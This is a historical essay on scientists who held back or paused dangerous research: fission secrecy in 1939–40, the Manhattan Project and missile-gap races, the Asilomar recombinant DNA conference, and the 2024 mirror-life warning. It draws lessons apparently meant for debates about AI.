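In February, Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it. With Albert Einstein's help, he also warned the government that he would publish the paper unless officials asked him not to and took some action on uranium. He wanted to slow uranium research in Germany while speeding it up in the United States.

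That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson finished measuring how readily graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs neutrons. The result mattered a great deal for reactors. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Anderson found that graphite absorbed very few. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper. This time, however, Pegram sided with Szilard and asked Fermi not to publish.

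In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper he intended for the *Physical Review*. Turner had worked out that the common form of uranium, which does not itself sustain a chain reaction, would absorb neutrons in a reactor and turn into a new element that should split easily. That element was plutonium, and chemists could separate it from uranium far more easily than they could isolate uranium's rare fissionable form. Weart calls the paper a prescription for the easiest route to a bomb, although Turner hadn't realized he had written one. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

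On June 15 the same journal printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, two physicists at Berkeley who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not seen neptunium's connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication. The incident showed that voluntary silence works only if authors recognize that their results are dangerous.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had found a way around this weakness. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he used a post on one of its committees to propose a plan to journal editors. They would send him papers related to fission before printing them, and his committee would release the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a few researchers. The journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgment of their authors'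 public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government participation.

The system lasted, and two papers on plutonium that physicists submitted in January and March 1941 appeared only after the war (APS News, 2024). TIME reported during the war that voluntary censorship by then covered all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

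### What secrecy achieved

Weart's strongest claim is that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Fermi had published his value for carbon's neutron absorption. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which was rare, and never obtained enough of it.

Newer research weakens this claim. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. A good moderator absorbs few neutrons, and physicists measure a nucleus's tendency to absorb them in millibarns. Walther Bothe, who tested German graphite in January 1941, calculated 7.5 millibarns for carbon itself, while the modern value is about 3.2. He attributed absorption by traces of boron to the carbon, because a colleague's earlier test had found no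 boron in such graphite. Like Fermi, he also used an inaccurate figure for how carbon scatters neutrons.

But Bothe was right that the graphite was a poor moderator. It held about seven boron atoms per million, more than any graphite Fermi's team considered. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, found the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the program in February 1942, it knew about the impurity and judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans solved the problem that year with exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and the highest priority for war production. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

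Fermi also arrived at his withheld value of 3.0 millibarns partly by luck. It was close to the true value for pure carbon but too low for the commercial graphite he had tested. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German program, had predicted the same number, so publishing it might have led Bothe to look for boron sooner, though it would not have given Germany cleaner coke. Ord adds that Soviet physicists published graphite's good properties as a moderator in 1940, but that the countries that could have used this information apparently overlooked it.

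Withholding Turner's paper gained even less against Germany. According to Ord, the Germans worked out the plutonium route for themselves in July 1940, less than two months after Turner wrote to Szilard. Fritz Houtermans, another physicist in Germany, explained the route in an internal report in August 1941. *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (2024) describes how he drew on fission theory published in 1939 and cited the Paris and Columbia experiments on neutrons. By 1940 a capable physicist could use published work to reconstruct much of what the Americans were hiding.

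The Soviet Union is a better case for secrecy. Its physicists learned of plutonium's value only through spies in 1943, and they read the neptunium letter three years late. However, Soviet scientists also inferred that the United States was working on a bomb when well-known names disappeared from American journals.

Katja Grace investigated the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report*, she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation," meaning on average across the ways events could have gone. The delay may have made little difference, because the German program fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The graphite research supports her conclusion over Weart's. Still, Szilard could not have known in 1940 that Germany would run short of pure coke, and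 withholding the papers had little downside.

### Why agreement failed in 1939 and held in 1940

Credit for discoveries does not explain the change, although the French feared losing it. The telegram of March 1939 had already offered to protect credit by using the date on which a journal received a paper, and Breit offered much the same. The French lacked confidence that others would keep to the agreement.

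Breit needed much less trust from his colleagues than Szilard had. Szilard's plan required laboratories in at least four countries to hold back, and one refusal was enough to ruin it. By 1940 the war had silenced the British, French and Germans, so Breit had to persuade only the Americans. He could do this through a few editors, because nearly every important American physics paper went through the *Physical Review*. A researcher who stayed silent no longer had to worry that a nearby competitor would publish first. Breit also wrote with the standing of a National Academy committee member. Weart thinks that even the French might have taken Szilard's 1939 plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it.

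The war also changed what physicists thought was at stake. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis." German troops were then pursuing the defeated French army. The official American account, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, before the attack on France, whereas Weart puts it around the beginning of June. If Smyth is right, France's defeat didn't inspire the plan, but it probably helped persuade the people who had to carry it out. Because the war and the simpler procedure came at the same time, we can't tell from this case whether Breit's committee would have worked in peacetime.

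The physicists expected the secrecy to be temporary. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (Esposito, 2008) quotes Fermi, who called it "an unwelcome necessity of the war" and complained that it had continued afterward. Wellerstein told Grace that control of the secrecy passed from individual scientists to journals, then to civilian officials, and by 1943 to the army. Even military planners expected to lift most of the restrictions soon after the war.

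## The Manhattan Project and the missile gap: races against rivals who were not racing

The physicists who withheld their results in 1940 feared a German atomic bomb, and many of them went on to build an American one for the same reason. But in 1942 Germany decided not to attempt a full-scale bomb program. In the late 1950s American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake them in long-range missiles. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, treats both episodes as mistaken races, in which one side speeds up because it wrongly believes that a rival is racing. He argues that they led to dangerous weapons being built years earlier, and he wanted to warn AI researchers who might one day call for a race against China. He is right that the rivals weren't racing, but his estimates of the time lost are much less certain.

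### The German decision of 1942

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with Szilard's help, telling President Franklin Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. Roosevelt approved a larger effort in October 1941, and the following year the army took charge of what became known as the Manhattan Project. At its peak the project used 0.4 percent of American GDP. The Congressional Research Service (2009) put its cost over five fiscal years at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars.

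Belfield gives three reasons why Germany did not do the same. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed its raw materials and workers for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

Germany decided against a bomb gradually, though Belfield's timeline has Hitler making the decision in June 1942. By then, according to the historian Mark Walker, the army's weapons office had concluded that uranium research could not influence the outcome of the war and had handed it to a civilian agency. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* recounts that Heisenberg expressed his doubts at a meeting with Speer's delegation that June. Speer then funded the V-2 rocket,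 which cost about 2 billion marks, compared with about 10 million for the whole wartime nuclear program.

Historians still disagree about how hard the German physicists tried. Walker thinks they did as much as they could with what they had. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) argues that a German bomb program "was never started," because the physicists never worked out how a bomb would function and nobody asked them to. Both sides agree that Germany made no industrial effort to build a bomb.

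Popp and his co-authors also estimated that such an effort could not have produced a uranium bomb. The American plants that separated uranium cost about $1.2 billion and by the end of the war used almost 1 percent of the country's electricity. By their estimate, Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944, but only if it had started an aggressive program by about mid-1940. If they are right, Germany was already about two years too late when Heisenberg met Speer.

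### Whether the fear was reasonable

Nobody in America could have known in 1939 that Germany would not race to build the bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and the German army soon had a secret project. Ord notes that Germany's political commitment was at first stronger than that of the United States. He adds that Germany had enough industry, since it spent more on the V-2 than the Americans spent on the bomb. Walker judges the two countries' results comparable until the summer of 1942. Belfield says the scientists were arguably right to join the Manhattan Project, given what they knew.

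The timing of the spending is harder to defend. Ord counts $15 million spent before September 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the three years after, so the project spent more than 99 percent of the money after Germany had dropped out of the race. In June 1942, the month of Speer's meeting, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence reports to support this and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew.

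Better information about the German program might have existed. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* discusses a claim that Paul Rosbaud, a British spy in Germany, reported that Germany had decided to give up on a bomb, though the documentation is thin. Ord is surprised that the Americans and British spied so little on a program they feared so much. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't rely on this while any evidence pointed the other way.

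A simple calculation shows why Groves was so hard to persuade. Let p be the chance that a rival is racing, H the harm if it wins unopposed, and C the harm that racing itself does. If racing reliably prevents the rival's victory, it is worthwhile when

pH > C, or p > C/H

Suppose that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been 50 times as bad as the harm from racing. Racing is then worthwhile if the chance of a German program is above 2 percent, so a report that lowers the chance from 50 percent to 5 percent doesn't change the decision. But if racing also starts a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, it does much more harm. If a Nazi monopoly would be only five times as bad as that harm, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and the same report is a reason to stop. Whether to continue in 1944 therefore depended on both intelligence about Germany and how bad the bomb's long-term consequences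 would be.

### How much the race sped up the bomb

Belfield thinks it is reasonable to assume that the United States would not have made its crash effort to build an atomic bomb if scientists had not called for it. Einstein's letter is a weak example of their influence. It led Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium, but Katja Grace's study for MIRI concluded that this committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

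Ord's history supports her. The committee made little progress for years under Lyman Briggs. In 1941 Britain's MAUD committee reported that a bomb was practical, and Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and they pressed for action in Washington.

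The fear of Germany still mattered, because it had also led to the British program. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in England, started that program with a 1940 memorandum, in which they argued that the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of retaliating with another. Overconfidence about the cost probably helped too. The MAUD report estimated that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that.

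After the war, Einstein said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. If Grace is right, the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time anyway.

Belfield thinks the race as a whole may have brought the bomb forward by "perhaps a decade," because a peacetime government would have found it hard to justify spending 0.4 percent of GDP on it. The whole project cost only as much as nine days of American war spending, but it would have been much more conspicuous in peacetime. Governments would also have been less willing to spend so much before anyone had proved that a bomb could work. The Soviets expanded their program as soon as Hiroshima showed that it could.

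But the Congressional Research Service found that the Apollo moon program, in peacetime, also peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was enough to justify that spending, and it could have justified spending on a bomb. A later bomb program might also have been cheaper. The plutonium plant at Hanford took only about a fifth of the Manhattan Project's budget, and after the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union built centrifuges that separated uranium about 50 times as efficiently as the wartime methods.

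A delay of several years is plausible, then, but ten years is a guess. The difference matters because Belfield hopes that international control would have been easier if the first bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953, which would have required a delay of almost eight years. With a five-year delay, the bomb would have appeared in 1950, while Stalin was still in power.

### Rotblat's departure

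The physicists did examine one possible accident promptly. In 1942 Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone. He and his colleagues did further calculations and concluded it could not happen, though secrecy prevented outsiders from checking their work.

The scientists had much less opportunity to consider what governments would do with a working bomb. Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small group of senior officials, and Vannevar Bush, his science adviser, told the scientists not to discuss it or suggest ideas. These restrictions, as well as urgency, led them to postpone the subject.

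Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had thought of the atomic bomb in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind. He started work on it after Germany invaded Poland, because he believed only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that this reason began to collapse when he arrived at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, in early 1944. If the Americans needed such an enormous effort, he reasoned, the Germans could hardly be close, but he stayed in case they had found a shortcut.

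In March 1944, as Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account*, Groves said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to take atomic secrets to the Soviets. He showed that parts of it were invented, and the chief of intelligence admitted it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve and, according to Belfield, was the only scientist to resign.

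Rotblat gave several reasons why colleagues who, like him, had joined because of Germany stayed on. The most common was that they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. He thought that most scientists at the laboratory had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. He wrote this about 40 years later, and he had not been free to discuss his reasons when he left, so his account is better evidence that colleagues had these motives than of how common each one was. Belfield thinks it is probably harder to stop a crash program than to avoid starting one.

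### Bohr, Franck and Szilard try to change policy

In 1944, earlier than most, Niels Bohr tried to prevent a nuclear arms race. He urged the American and British leaders to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping that this would build trust. According to a study by Ord, summarized in *Linkpost* (Langosco, 2022), Winston Churchill rejected the idea outright. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed, but a month later he and Churchill signed a secret agreement to keep the project hidden, continue developing nuclear weapons after the war, and put Bohr under surveillance. Ord points out that, in hindsight, openness would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets. He is unsure whether it would have prevented the Cold War, or whether it was a good idea given what people knew at the time.

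In the spring of 1945 Szilard prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt, who died before he could read it. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion, so the money already spent had become a reason to use the bomb.

*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by a committee of seven scientists in Chicago that included Szilard, made a more detailed case. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. They suggested that such control could work by either rationing uranium ore or keeping an account of every pound mined. If control was hopeless, they thought the United States should keep the bomb hidden for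 as long as possible, because the arms race would start as soon as others knew it worked.

The Franck committee started work after the main decision. On June 1, the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Four leading physicists on the Interim Committee's scientific panel, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, then considered whether a demonstration could end the war. The museum quotes their conclusion that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

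Szilard's next appeal, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked for less. He and 69 colleagues accepted that atomic attacks might be an effective method of warfare. They asked President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. They also said that Germany's defeat had removed the danger that had made them build it. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard reminded colleagues that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and said that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence.

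Szilard dated the petition July 17, twenty days before the attack on Hiroshima. Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw it in time, according to the museum's introduction to *Szilard Petition*. Teller, another physicist, did not share the petition's view of the future. He thought using a bomb might help people see how terrible such weapons were, and so make nuclear peace more likely.

The Franck committee and the petitioners were clearly late, but Bohr's failure suggests that starting earlier would not have been enough. He had a year to spare and access to both leaders. The study Langosco reviewed concludes that experts can reliably influence a decision only if they make it themselves. Langosco accepts the weaker claim that experts need to understand the institutions they hope to influence. One of his readers objected that scientists have had more success when governments' interests were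 closer to their own. That explanation fits Bohr's case better, because Churchill listened to him but did not want to share the bomb with Stalin.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. It launched the satellite Sputnik in October. A month later the Gaither Report, by a panel advising President Dwight Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor. By the summer of 1958, American intelligence agencies expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and possibly as early as 1959.

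The forecast frightened analysts because the United States relied on bombers to retaliate against a nuclear attack. A few hundred missiles could destroy most of the bombers on the ground, so the Soviets might attack or use the threat of attack to get their way. Daniel Ellsberg was a young analyst at RAND, which did research for the Air Force. He worked 70-hour weeks on the problem and didn't join the pension plan because he was so sure that war was coming.

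In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. Ellsberg thought the estimate also undermined the belief that the Soviets were planning a first strike, since they had passed up their only chance to prepare one. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had been working "conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem."

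Belfield suggests the scare brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years. This is plausible for the stockpiles but not for the invention, because the Soviets had a working ICBM before the Gaither Report and the United States had already tried and failed to launch one in June 1957.

The mistake was hard to correct. Army and Navy analysts had doubted the gap in the 1950s, but their superiors sidelined them. The government classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret, so few people learned of it, and it did not slow the American build-up. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, made clear in a speech that Washington knew the Soviets were bluffing. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and Belfield thinks Khrushchev took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days after the speech, the Soviets exploded the largest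 nuclear bomb ever tested. They must have started preparing the test before the speech, so the speech can't fully explain it.

### The security dilemma

Belfield treats mistaken races as part of a wider problem called the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. A state that feels threatened builds weapons to protect itself. Its neighbor can't be sure the weapons are only for defense, so it builds more of its own. The first state sees this as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up less safe, even if neither wanted to attack.

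Because of this dilemma, a mistaken race can turn into a real one. With four missiles against forty American ones, Soviet planners had good reason to fear a first strike. About five years after the American build-up began, they started a large build-up of their own. The timing does not prove that they were reacting to the Americans, since they might have built the missiles anyway.

Unilateral restraint does not always solve the problem either. President Richard Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States would give up its biological weapons, and it destroyed them. The Soviets assumed the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and partly for that reason they secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. They would have needed a way to verify American compliance to be reassured.

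### Mistakes in the other direction

Governments also underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Belfield attributes their speed to spying, and Ord says spying is often estimated to have saved them one or two years. By that estimate, they would have beaten the forecast by several years even without spies. The Franck committee had come much closer, predicting that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

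| What Americans expected | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|
| German atomic bombs in 1943 (Compton's warning) | Germany had only a small research program |
| Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers in the mid-1950s | 30 of the main type in 1956, and 93 ever built |
| Several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| A Soviet atomic bomb after about ten years | A test four years after Hiroshima |

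Germany made the opposite mistake from Compton. Popp and his co-authors think German intelligence had no idea how large the Manhattan Project was, even though the project employed about one in every 250 Americans at some point.

These cases can't show which error is more common. When a reader raised this objection, Belfield agreed that his sample was not representative and said he meant the essay as a cautionary tale. Another reader thought that Belfield was judging with hindsight and that the wartime leaders had made the right decision under uncertainty. Belfield replied that he was more struck that the Americans kept building after they learned, in both 1944 and 1961, that their rival was far behind.

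The missile race did, however, lead people to think seriously about how to control such weapons. In 1960 and 1961, researchers connected with a joint Harvard and MIT seminar published several founding works on arms control, including *Strategy and Arms Control* by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, they could discuss policy openly. Many members of the seminar later joined the government, and some contributed to the first nuclear arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972.

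## Recombinant DNA in 1975 and mirror life in 2024: pausing research before harm

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with a new way of combining genes. Nearly everyone complied, in peacetime and without any law requiring it, which was far more than Szilard had achieved in 1939. Fifty years later, another group of biologists asked their colleagues never to build mirror life, a kind of organism that does not yet exist. Both groups acted before anyone was harmed, but only the second considered deliberate misuse as well as accidents.

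### The moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. If they insert it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it as it multiplies. Drug makers now use such bacteria to produce insulin, but in the early 1970s nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus could spread cancer.

According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), in the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described a plan to put DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The first objection came from Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher outside Berg's laboratory, who worried that the bacteria might carry the virus's DNA into the human population. Berg was indignant, but he dropped that part of the plan.

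In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the method so simple that, as Berg put it, anybody could do anything. When scientists phoned Berg for materials, he asked about the dangers of their experiments and found that they had not thought about any. That June, researchers at a conference on nucleic acids voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy was slow to respond, so Berg put together a committee himself.

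In the committee's letter, reproduced in *Asilomar* (Baltimore, 2017), the signers asked for a voluntary halt to two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new combinations of antibiotic resistance, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait. David Baltimore, a virologist who signed the letter and helped organize the later meeting, knew of no violations of the halt except in the Soviet Union.

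Berg's committee had several advantages over Szilard. Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the simplified method, signed the letter, whereas Fermi had opposed Szilard's plan. Three leading journals published the letter at the same time, so researchers could see that their competitors had received the same request. The committee also proposed an international meeting early the next year, which gave researchers a good idea of how long they would have to wait, whereas Szilard had wanted silence for as long as publication might do harm.

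### Matching containment to risk

The meeting took place from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, including 21 from the news media. Berg had looked for a precedent, even studying Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, but found none he could follow.

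The scientists had trouble agreeing because they had almost no data. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, regretted signing the 1974 letter and wanted the moratorium lifted with or without guidelines. On the last evening, several lawyers told the audience that scientists could be personally liable for accidents. One of them, Alexander Capron, said the scientists were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments," because that was a decision for society. He later recalled that the lawyers also warned the researchers that others would step in if they did not take the lead in being careful (Michigan Public, 2025).

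The organizers worked through the night on a proposal that matched the strictness of the precautions to the estimated danger, instead of simply banning or allowing the research. They sorted experiments into four levels, with putting frog genes into a bacterium near the bottom and putting cancer-causing genes into a human virus near the top. Researchers would use physical containment, such as specially equipped laboratories, and biological containment, such as bacteria that spread less easily. Some participants had already begun designing safer bacteria in their free time at the meeting. The participants debated the proposal section by section and voted by a show of hands, with few objections to the main principle.

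The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted interim rules based on this proposal almost at once. Its full guidelines of June 1976 kept stricter containment for riskier experiments. They applied to federally funded laboratories, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them local law after months of hearings. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research.

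None of the feared accidents happened. In February 1978 Berg drafted a letter saying that more than 250 studies had given no sign of harm to people or the environment. NIH relaxed the guidelines later that year, moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern in January 1980, and made the rules voluntary in 1981. Baltimore thinks NIH could loosen the guidelines because they were not law and scientists judged them.

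Researchers did Berg's 250 studies under containment, so the studies showed that the precautions had not failed, but not that the experiments would have been safe without them. The decades of work under looser rules are stronger evidence of safety. Baltimore now considers the original guidelines too strict, and Watson was already calling the whole affair "hopelessly overblown" in 1977.

The pause therefore prevented no known disaster. It delayed some experiments by about seven months, and researchers then had to take extra precautions for a few years. That was reasonable when nobody could estimate the risk. The rules were also easy to undo, which Collingridge later recommended for controls on technologies whose effects are unknown.

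### Why weapons were not on the agenda

Asilomar dealt with safety but not misuse. Its program covered three areas of biology, along with ethical and legal concerns. Baltimore recalled that the organizers left biological warfare and the alteration of human genes for the future.

Matthew Cobb, a historian of genetics, investigated this omission in *Money and murder* (2025), and South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* summarizes his findings. In his account, the organizers knew that many participants were worried about weapons, but ruled out discussing them because they expected the subject to cause alarm. They said that the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, already covered it. A statement accompanying the final recommendations made only a weak reference to biological warfare.

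The treaty did not justify much confidence. It provided for no inspections, and it came into force only in March 1975, a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union had signed it but was starting a secret program to make weapons with the new methods. The Soviet government had been hostile to genetics for decades, and its molecular biologists had agreed to work on weapons in return for much more laboratory funding. The three internationally respected scientists it sent to Asilomar hid their connection to the program and encouraged the belief that Soviet science was far behind, and apparently nobody noticed the deception.

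Scientists knew that biological weapons were a danger, but they did not know about the Soviet program. Distillations describes concern about these weapons among scientists and journalists even before the 1974 letter, and the subject came up at Asilomar although it was not on the agenda.

An open debate would probably not have stopped the program. The Soviet delegates could have denied that it existed, and their government was already prepared to break a treaty. A debate could have made more difference in the West, where biologists might have called publicly for inspections or pointed out that rules against laboratory accidents cannot stop a government that wants a dangerous organism. Governments could still have ignored them, as Churchill had ignored Bohr.

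Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* quotes a harsher explanation for the omission from the historian Susan Wright. She thinks the conference was meant to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, so the organizers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. Biosafety Now campaigns for stricter controls on research, but Wright's view fits another omission. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg learned that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. He was horrified but kept quiet, because the participants might have concluded that the meeting's real purpose was to let people start making money. The patent eventually earned the universities and the inventors about $255 million.

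### The case for a narrow agenda

The organizers' best defense is that they reached an agreement. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that the 1975 meeting had one limited aim, which the participants could achieve by voting. They still nearly failed. A debate about Soviet intentions could easily have used up the time they needed to settle the laboratory rules.

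Cobb compares this with the February 2025 meeting at Asilomar that marked the fiftieth anniversary. About 300 people from six continents discussed weapons, AI, synthetic cells, the release of modified organisms and public involvement in biotechnology. They could not agree on a single statement for each theme, so the organizers published 27 "entreaties," each endorsed by at least a tenth of the participants. The participants hardly discussed experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organizers had wanted them to.

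The comparison supports a narrow agenda, but it does not show that the organizers had to leave out weapons in particular. The 2025 meeting had many more subjects and a much more varied group of participants. In 1975 the organizers could have limited the meeting to accidents and asked another group to study weapons, as Berg's committee had asked NIH to set up a group on laboratory hazards. The narrow agenda was a good way to get rules for accidents, but relying on the treaty meant that nobody took responsibility for weapons.

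### The warning about mirror life

One of the appeals made in 2025 concerned mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror organism would do the opposite.

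Immune systems often recognize bacteria by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or fight a mirror bacterium. Many natural enemies of bacteria might also be unable to attack it. It could therefore spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, along with a separate 299-page technical report. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote that they could not rule out mirror organisms causing deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought scientists were probably at least ten years away from being able to make such an organism. The authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

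Some of the authors were giving up their own research goals. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation had awarded about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, to work toward mirror cells. Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah, had also hoped to help create mirror life. Both now said that nobody should create it.

Adamala and colleagues thought containment, the main solution of 1975, could not make mirror bacteria acceptable, because laboratories have accidents and someone could deliberately remove the safeguards. They recommended a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and said funders should refuse to pay for it. They saw no need for new restrictions on most work with individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, and wanted research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

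### Thirty-two years between warning and action

Scientists had raised this danger long before 2024. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) quotes scientists who wrote in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life." They urged anyone planning to make such life to consider the matter in detail first.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes why so few people did. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who later helped lead the effort to examine the risks, said the question had seemed almost entirely theoretical 20 years earlier. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation, and they were enthusiastic about mirror bacteria. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalled that no immunologist or infectious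 disease specialist was in the room. Chemists making mirror molecules and biologists trying to build cells also knew little about each other's progress.

Like Pollack in 1971, Kevin Esvelt of MIT pressed the issue but was not trying to build the thing he was worried about. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that had been studying catastrophic biological risks, began paying him in 2019 to investigate biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt took his concerns to Relman in February 2022, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman asked leading immunologists, ecologists and microbiologists, but none could reassure him. A larger group, including Adamala, then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human survival.

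This work started late relative to the first warning, but early relative to when the technology will probably arrive. If serious work started in 2022 and mirror bacteria become possible in 2034, there will have been 12 years for safety work. The scientists in 1974 had no such lead time, because the method they were worried about already worked. The researchers trying to build mirror life were lucky that it was so difficult, because they had ignored the danger for as long as Hinton ignored the danger of superintelligence.

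### Where the matter stood in 2026

By 2026, research aimed at building mirror organisms seemed to have stopped. In July, BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reported that no groups were known to be pursuing it. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not pay for such work, and a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But Ireland found no binding moratorium in February, and in October The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* still called for global rules and warned that synthetic biology and AI were bringing mirror life closer.

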